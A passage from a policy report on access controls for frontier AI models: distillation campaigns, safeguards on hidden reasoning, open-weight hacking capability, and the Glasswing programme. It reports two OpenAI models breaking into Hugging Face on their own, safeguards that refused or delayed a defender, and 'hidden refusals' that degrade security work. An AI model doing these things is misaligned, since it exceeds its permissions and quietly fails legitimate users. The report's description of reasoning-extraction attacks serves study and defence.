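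OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign's operators wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. The reasoning can contain steps that the answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training another model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reported that the operators' attempts did not necessarily succeed.

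The table compares four of these disclosures. The companies supplied the counts, and the last column is simple division.

| Who the company blames | Accounts | Requests or exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (reported in February) | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba (May to July) | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day | Up to about 860 a day at the peak |
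| Moonshot AI (ten days) | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Operators partly linked to Moonshot AI (24 and 25 July) | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

A provider may notice an account that sends 860 requests a day, though a busy company's software could easily send more. One that sends four requests in two days looks like any other, so the provider has to find what the 4,000 accounts have in common.

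The requests may be harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. A student could send that prompt for good reasons, and Anthropic became suspicious only because coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

Distillation is also a normal way to build models. Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and in an issue brief the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against discouraging authorised distillation. Whether distillation is acceptable depends on the provider's permission. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the Chinese campaigns a breach of their terms of service, a contractual violation.

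#### How strong is the evidence against the laboratories?

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Such a quick and coordinated move fits an effort to collect training data, though ordinary customers also try new models.

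Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was connected.

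In July, Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Nobody outside the companies can check either side's claims, because the server logs and the training data are private. The American companies also compete with the laboratories they accuse. But publishing the logs could expose customers' data and help the operators avoid detection, so the secrecy doesn't mean the accusations are false.

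The US government has backed the companies. In a memorandum to federal departments on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

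The memorandum imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that a House committee had approved the day before. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine who had carried out such campaigns, require a public list of those responsible, and allow the president to impose sanctions. An official assessment could at least show whether the government has evidence beyond what the companies told it.

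### What the companies' new defences achieve

On 20 November, OpenAI said in an update, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, that it was acting each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation campaigns, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reported. The pace had risen markedly over the summer. The increase might reflect more copying, better detection, or new accounts replacing those OpenAI had closed. The number of bans doesn't show how much data the operators collected before they lost their accounts.

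OpenAI also tested how well its models protect their reasoning by having six other models attack them automatically and adapt to the results. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. When they tried to recover reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

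In 16,000 attempts, the number the operators made in July, a 54.0% success rate would yield 8,640 pieces of reasoning and a 0.2% rate would yield 32. That would be a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and real attackers may use methods that its six models did not. OpenAI also changed both the model and the safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The company says it is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

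The test covers only hidden reasoning, and a copier can still learn from the answers that every customer sees. To study this, OpenAI trained two copies of the same "student" model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student got the exact reasoning, while the other got what an ordinary user would see, including summaries of the reasoning.

After the first stage of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After more training, it stayed ahead only when both students could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other student did better. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability. But the experiment suggests that a copier can learn a great deal without it, so a 99% fall in stolen reasoning would not reduce copying by the same amount.

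Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. On 12 October it said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's new safeguards pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards copying OpenAI's models, which had looser defences at the time. None of the three companies accused or targeted in that account, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI, has confirmed it. If it is true, Anthropic's safeguards protected Claude but did less to prevent distillation in general.

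### How much do rivals owe to distillation?

Anthropic says that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. It defends American export controls on chips by arguing that this progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because some of it comes from copying. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly warns that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil.

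The Just Security article is more cautious, although it calls for the government to sanction the laboratories. It takes the scale and persistence of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is valuable to the laboratories, but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central it is to any one laboratory's work.

Chinese developers have also made important discoveries. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, citing a DeepSeek technique as an example. But it argues that they mostly use these advances to build products like American ones. A former ByteDance researcher said that some laboratories distilled Claude because they were short of chips and good data, and because distillation was fast.

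ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thinks distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with Claude but make Claude hard to overtake. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

How much the copied data helped probably differs between laboratories. If each exchange in Anthropic's February disclosure gave the copier 2,000 tokens of training data, DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million tokens and MiniMax about 26 billion. Developers train large models on trillions. DeepSeek's share is too small to teach a model most of what it knows, though a small set of well-chosen examples can improve a particular skill. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data. OpenAI's experiment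 did not do this, because it compared two kinds of copied data.

### Keys, records and shared warnings

Providers can make accounts harder to share or steal with device-bound credentials. These are login secrets that stay in the hardware of a phone, computer or security key, so a thief cannot copy them and use them elsewhere. They would help against the kind of theft that Microsoft alleged, but would do much less to stop a contractor from giving his friends access, because he has the right device and can submit their requests himself.

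These credentials could also make large networks of accounts more expensive. If every account needed its own $30 security key, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would have cost another $720,000. Honest customers would have to buy keys too, so the requirement suits a small programme for trusted users better than a service for the public.

Stored records help after something has gone wrong. They would not have kept the forum's members away from Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could use them to check whether the group really avoided hacking and whether it used other unreleased models. The vendor's records are needed too, because Anthropic may see only that a request came from the vendor, while the vendor's logs may show which login was used. If two people share that login, neither set of records will show which of them made the request.

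Monitoring for distillation works best when the provider compares accounts with each other. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, matching patterns of requests and coordinated timing. Innocent groups can look similar. If 300 students at one university ask Claude about the same assignment the night before it is due, they will send near-identical questions at the same time, perhaps over the same network. A provider that closed all 300 accounts automatically would punish students who had done nothing wrong.

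Anthropic says its new system has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. The effect on customers depends on whether that is a share of accounts or of requests. If it is a share of accounts, the system could flag up to 1,000 of every million innocent customers. If it is a share of requests, a customer who sends many could have some blocked every day.

Shared warnings would make it harder for someone copying a model to move from one provider to another. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI reported its July findings through the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. OpenAI is also trying to ensure that its models have the same protections when partners host them.

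Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed them to tell each other. The article argues that narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will hold back without official guidance. American regulators issued such guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year.

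Sharing a list of banned customers also spreads mistakes, because it encourages other providers to copy the bans. If providers share a warning about a technical pattern instead, each can investigate for itself. In the screening example, if three providers each refused anyone rejected by one of them, the 19,998 legitimate applicants would lose access to all three. An applicant who won her appeal would regain only one account unless that provider told the other two about its mistake.

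## Do access controls reduce harm?

Because of access controls, some honest customers are refused access, lose privacy or are banned by mistake. These burdens may be justified if the controls prevent serious harm. But nobody can count the attacks that the controls prevented, and providers mostly report their own activity, such as the number of accounts they closed or software flaws their partners found.

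### The easiest remaining route

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that is capable enough and will help. A control on Claude therefore prevents harm only if that person's other options are worse.

Suppose an attacker can try a restricted service and an open-weight model. He has a 0.9 chance of getting into the service, and there is a 0.5 chance that the open-weight model is good enough for his purpose. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so he has a 0.95 chance that at least one works. The provider then adds checks that cut his chance of getting into the service to 0.1. The probability that both fail rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so he still has a 0.55 chance that at least one works.

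In this invented example, the checks reduce access to the service by 89% but the attacker's overall chance by only 42%. If the open-weight model had a 0.9 chance of being good enough, the same checks would lower his overall chance only from 0.99 to 0.91.

In practice, the routes are not independent. An experienced criminal with money can probably manage both, while a beginner may manage neither, so the checks mostly stop the people who were least likely to succeed. Blocking one route can also make another easier, because the people turned away become customers for anyone selling another way in. If the checks raised the second route's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, the attacker's overall chance would be 0.73 instead of 0.55. A content classifier, however, can reduce the chance of success on several routes at once, since it also works on stolen accounts.

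The example also treats the two models as equally useful. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may take longer or fail, so the value of a restriction depends on how much weaker the open-weight models are.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed-weight ones by an average of four months since January. This estimate uses an index of general ability, so the gap in hacking ability may be different.

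In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On a longer simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

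AISI warned against assuming that this result will hold in the future. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open-weight models might take much longer to match those gains. AISI also considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the gap in hacking ability at about 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure, from October, which puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. If Epoch counts from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 was at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

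#### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The gap also depends on the task. Open-weight models are much closer to the best closed-weight models at finding flaws than at writing code that exploits them, and an attacker has to do both. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* report on flaw-finding tests run by two security companies, Semgrep and A Security. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives the scores from exploit-writing tests run by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on Vals, a company that tested whole break-ins on simulated networks.

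| Task | Tester | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one common type of flaw | Semgrep | GLM-5.2: 39% | Claude Opus 4.6: 37% |
| Finding flaws planted in web applications | A Security | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |
| Breaking into simulated company networks | Vals | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| Writing exploits | CAISI | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% |

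A Security did not test any Anthropic models, so its result does not show that DeepSeek can match Mythos. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, told SC Media in the summer that Mythos stood out for its ability to write exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from Moonshot AI, came out soon afterwards. When the British and American institutes tested it in July, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

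The Vals test suggests that the gap had narrowed by November, at least for some attacks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to vetted customers, met 27 of 31 objectives in the harder scenario, and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The test used controlled networks built for it, and the four tests in the table differ too much to show a trend.

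The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks restrictions on the leading models achieve little. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he argues that a cheaper open model with better supporting software can equal those models, and notes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's findings this way. His argument is strongest for finding flaws, though a flaw may be easier to find after somebody else has announced it. It is weaker for writing exploits, where the restricted models had their clearest lead.

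#### How long a restriction can matter

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models followed it by four to seven months, they would match it between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight developers kept to the old trend, they would need seven months more, or 11 to 14 in total, and would match it between March and June 2027. SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

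In August, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models had not reached this level, so the American companies' programmes still controlled access to it. Epoch thought it was hard to say how long this would last, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the earlier trend.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another closed-weight model, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. OpenAI also restricts dangerous uses, so the release did not make this capability available to everyone. But Anthropic could no longer protect the public by itself, because an attacker could now look for a weakness in either company's controls.

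A restriction on hacking ability can therefore matter for months, and perhaps for a little over a year after an unusually large jump in capability. It can stop an attacker who would have acted during that time, but one willing to wait will eventually get a comparable model that no provider controls. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest, but not how many attacks followed.

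Developers can also use a delay to improve their own safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed a wide release of Mythos by four months for this reason, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai had only those two weeks to adjust its safeguards before anyone could remove them, whereas Anthropic can keep adjusting its own after a release.

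### Catching misusers after they start

The best-known case of a provider tracing misuse is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had disguised the purpose of its requests to Claude and used the model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days working out the scale of the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations.

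By the time Anthropic intervened, the group had already broken into a small number of its targets. Monitoring may have prevented further break-ins, and it gave the victims a warning they would not have received if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. Anthropic did not announce any arrests, and people who spy for a foreign government have little reason to fear losing an account or being sued in an American court.

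Less information is available about biological weapons. Amodei said Anthropic had blocked suspected attempts to use its models to develop them. The report of his remarks does not specify how many attempts there were, who made them or how far they had got, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic stopped a capable group or declined to answer some alarming questions.

Readers also can't tell from disclosed cases what share of misuse a provider catches. If a company reports 20 campaigns, there may have been 25 or 2,000. Independent testers could estimate the share by running authorised imitation campaigns and counting how many the provider notices. If it noticed 12 of 40, its detection rate for that kind of campaign would be about 30%. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, Anthropic apparently missed the outsiders who used Mythos Preview for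 two weeks, though they were only building simple websites.

Refusing a suspicious user can make them harder to trace, because they may move to an open-weight model, which they can run unobserved. If the provider keeps serving them, it can monitor what they do, but it may also help them carry out an attack. The better choice depends on how quickly the provider can recognise an attack and how much less useful the open-weight model would be to the user.

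Checks on customers also do not prevent harm that starts inside the provider. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were acting on their own, so checking customers' identities could not have prevented the break-in.

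### What defenders did with their head start

On 22 May 2026, six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

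The partner companies reported their total themselves. Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms checked most of the sample, and Anthropic checked the rest.

| Flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
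| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The flaws the model identified were usually real, but its severity ratings were often too high. Some flaws were reported without being checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said this was partly because many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It said it had probably also missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But it acknowledged that maintainers' limited capacity was also delaying patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

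The head start was already shrinking when Anthropic published these figures, because GPT-5.5 had been out for a month. The count predates the release of GLM-5.3 in August, so it doesn't show how many flaws had patches by then.

A generally available model, Claude Opus 4.7, also helped defenders. Anthropic's business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers were repairing their own code, which is faster than waiting for volunteers to do it, and Anthropic did not say how severe the flaws were. Even so, defenders can apparently do a lot of useful work with a model that the public can also buy.

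OpenAI has published less about results. In April it named participants in its trusted access programme but did not say how many flaws they had found or fixed. In a November post embedded in Mediafax's article, it said GPT-6 Cyber had been used in research on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Mozilla and Cisco were using the model, but it again gave no totals.

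#### An outside check on Glasswing

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, published an independent study of Glasswing in November. It covers October 2025 to September 2026 and compares 13 large companies that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. It uses public records of disclosed flaws rather than Anthropic's count.

Disclosures by the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese companies, or about 36 more per company each month. The Glasswing companies' own security teams went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, which is good evidence that the companies were finding new problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported a spike in disclosures after Mythos.

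The increase was only about 40% relative to 26 large companies outside China, and that estimate is less certain. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of those companies may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period may explain part of the difference, since the increase relative to Chinese companies was also smaller in the first two months than later. But large Western companies were better able to use other strong models, so the 120% probably overstates what Mythos Preview added for a company that could already buy Claude or GPT-5.5.

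Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. The companies fixed flaws reported by one outside programme about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. However, the study covers only flaws that the companies had disclosed, and many others may still have been waiting for repair. The 13 companies together disclosed about 470 more flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 in the first month.

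#### Did attacks fall?

Attackers initially exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies. The share also falls when companies disclose more flaws, so attacks did not necessarily fall by two thirds. For example, if a company discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves from 2% to 1%.

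Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing companies' newly disclosed flaws a month both before and after the launch, counting only flaws exploited within three months of disclosure. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate rise or fall. The extra disclosures did not lead to a wave of attacks, which was a real danger because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it.

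A benefit may appear later. Attackers who used a secret flaw in the summer of 2026 had probably prepared the attack before April, so repairs made since then could only prevent later attacks. Mosk also cannot tell whether customers installed the patches. Prompt installation matters more as open-weight models improve, because defenders can lose their head start before users have the repair. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for browser flaws whose repairs were public but had not yet reached users.

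### Defenders left outside

Glasswing was meant to protect critical infrastructure, but in April 2026 it did not include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for helping to protect that infrastructure in the US. CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was already using the model. Tech Brew, citing Axios, pointed out that the unauthorised group had got access before CISA did. Nobody has shown that CISA missed a particular threat as a result, but its exclusion supports the criticism that a company's choice of partners can be a poor guide to who needs a model.

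Excluding Chinese companies can also harm people outside China. Tenda, TP-Link and other companies in Mosk's comparison group make routers, and attackers infect flawed routers and cameras and link them into large networks. Attackers can use such a network against an American hospital as easily as a Chinese one. Anthropic has reasons not to give Mythos to companies under Chinese control, but flaws those companies miss may hurt people Anthropic wants to protect.

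Independent bug-bounty researchers responded by moving to other companies' software. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than a researcher with no such history. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' software outside China, and was no more likely to stop work. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. The move may have made other software safer. The study does not measure how researchers' income changed.

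Refusals can also hurt a defender in the middle of an attack. Safeguards did not stop OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, but they delayed Hugging Face when it tried to investigate with American models. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Tech Brew's *A tale of two AIs and an unexpected hack*.

Some security companies are preparing to do without the restricted models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, the security company Hacktron complains less about open refusals than about hidden ones, where a model does worse at security work and the user can't tell why. Hacktron also worries that a government could suddenly restrict a model the company relies on, as happened in June. In Hacktron's own test, open-weight models still trailed the best closed-weight ones, but not by much.

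Companies excluded from restricted models lose less if they can use open-weight models instead. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks. As these models improve, excluded companies have less reason to complain, but the restrictions also do less to hinder attackers, who can download the same models.

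### Measurements that would settle the question

Providers could publish rates of confirmed misuse for verified and unverified accounts. Suppose a provider found 2 misusers per 100,000 verified accounts and 20 per 100,000 unverified ones. The check might have kept attackers out, or the customers who agreed to it might already have been more honest. To find out, the provider could require the check from a random half of new applicants and compare misuse among all applicants in each half, including those who gave up. It would have to monitor both halves equally closely, since verified users often face fewer blocks. A single provider would still miss people who went on to misuse another company's model, so several providers would need to take part.

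Grey-market prices would show whether a check makes circumvention harder. Researchers should track how much more a verified account costs than an unverified one for the same service, because the price of a verified account alone may also rise when a better model comes out. Suppose a new check raised the difference from $10 to $40. If the difference stayed at $40, the check would be working, but if it fell back to $10 within a month, suppliers would have adapted. Researchers would need to start recording prices before the check was introduced.

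A high price does not prove that buyers get the restricted capability they paid for. The existing studies of relays did not test access to models reserved for vetted users. With the provider's permission and legal protection, independent researchers could buy from a random sample of sellers and record how often they received the capability and how long they kept it before the provider closed the account.

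Wrongful refusals need to be measured in two ways. An independent panel could review a random sample of rejected applications and estimate how many applicants deserved access. It could also give defenders at each level of access the same legitimate tasks every few months and count the refusals. The tasks should include responding to a live attack, when a defender can't wait two days for a decision on an application. Providers should publish the results by country and size of organisation, because a low average could hide a high rate among small firms and foreign hospitals.
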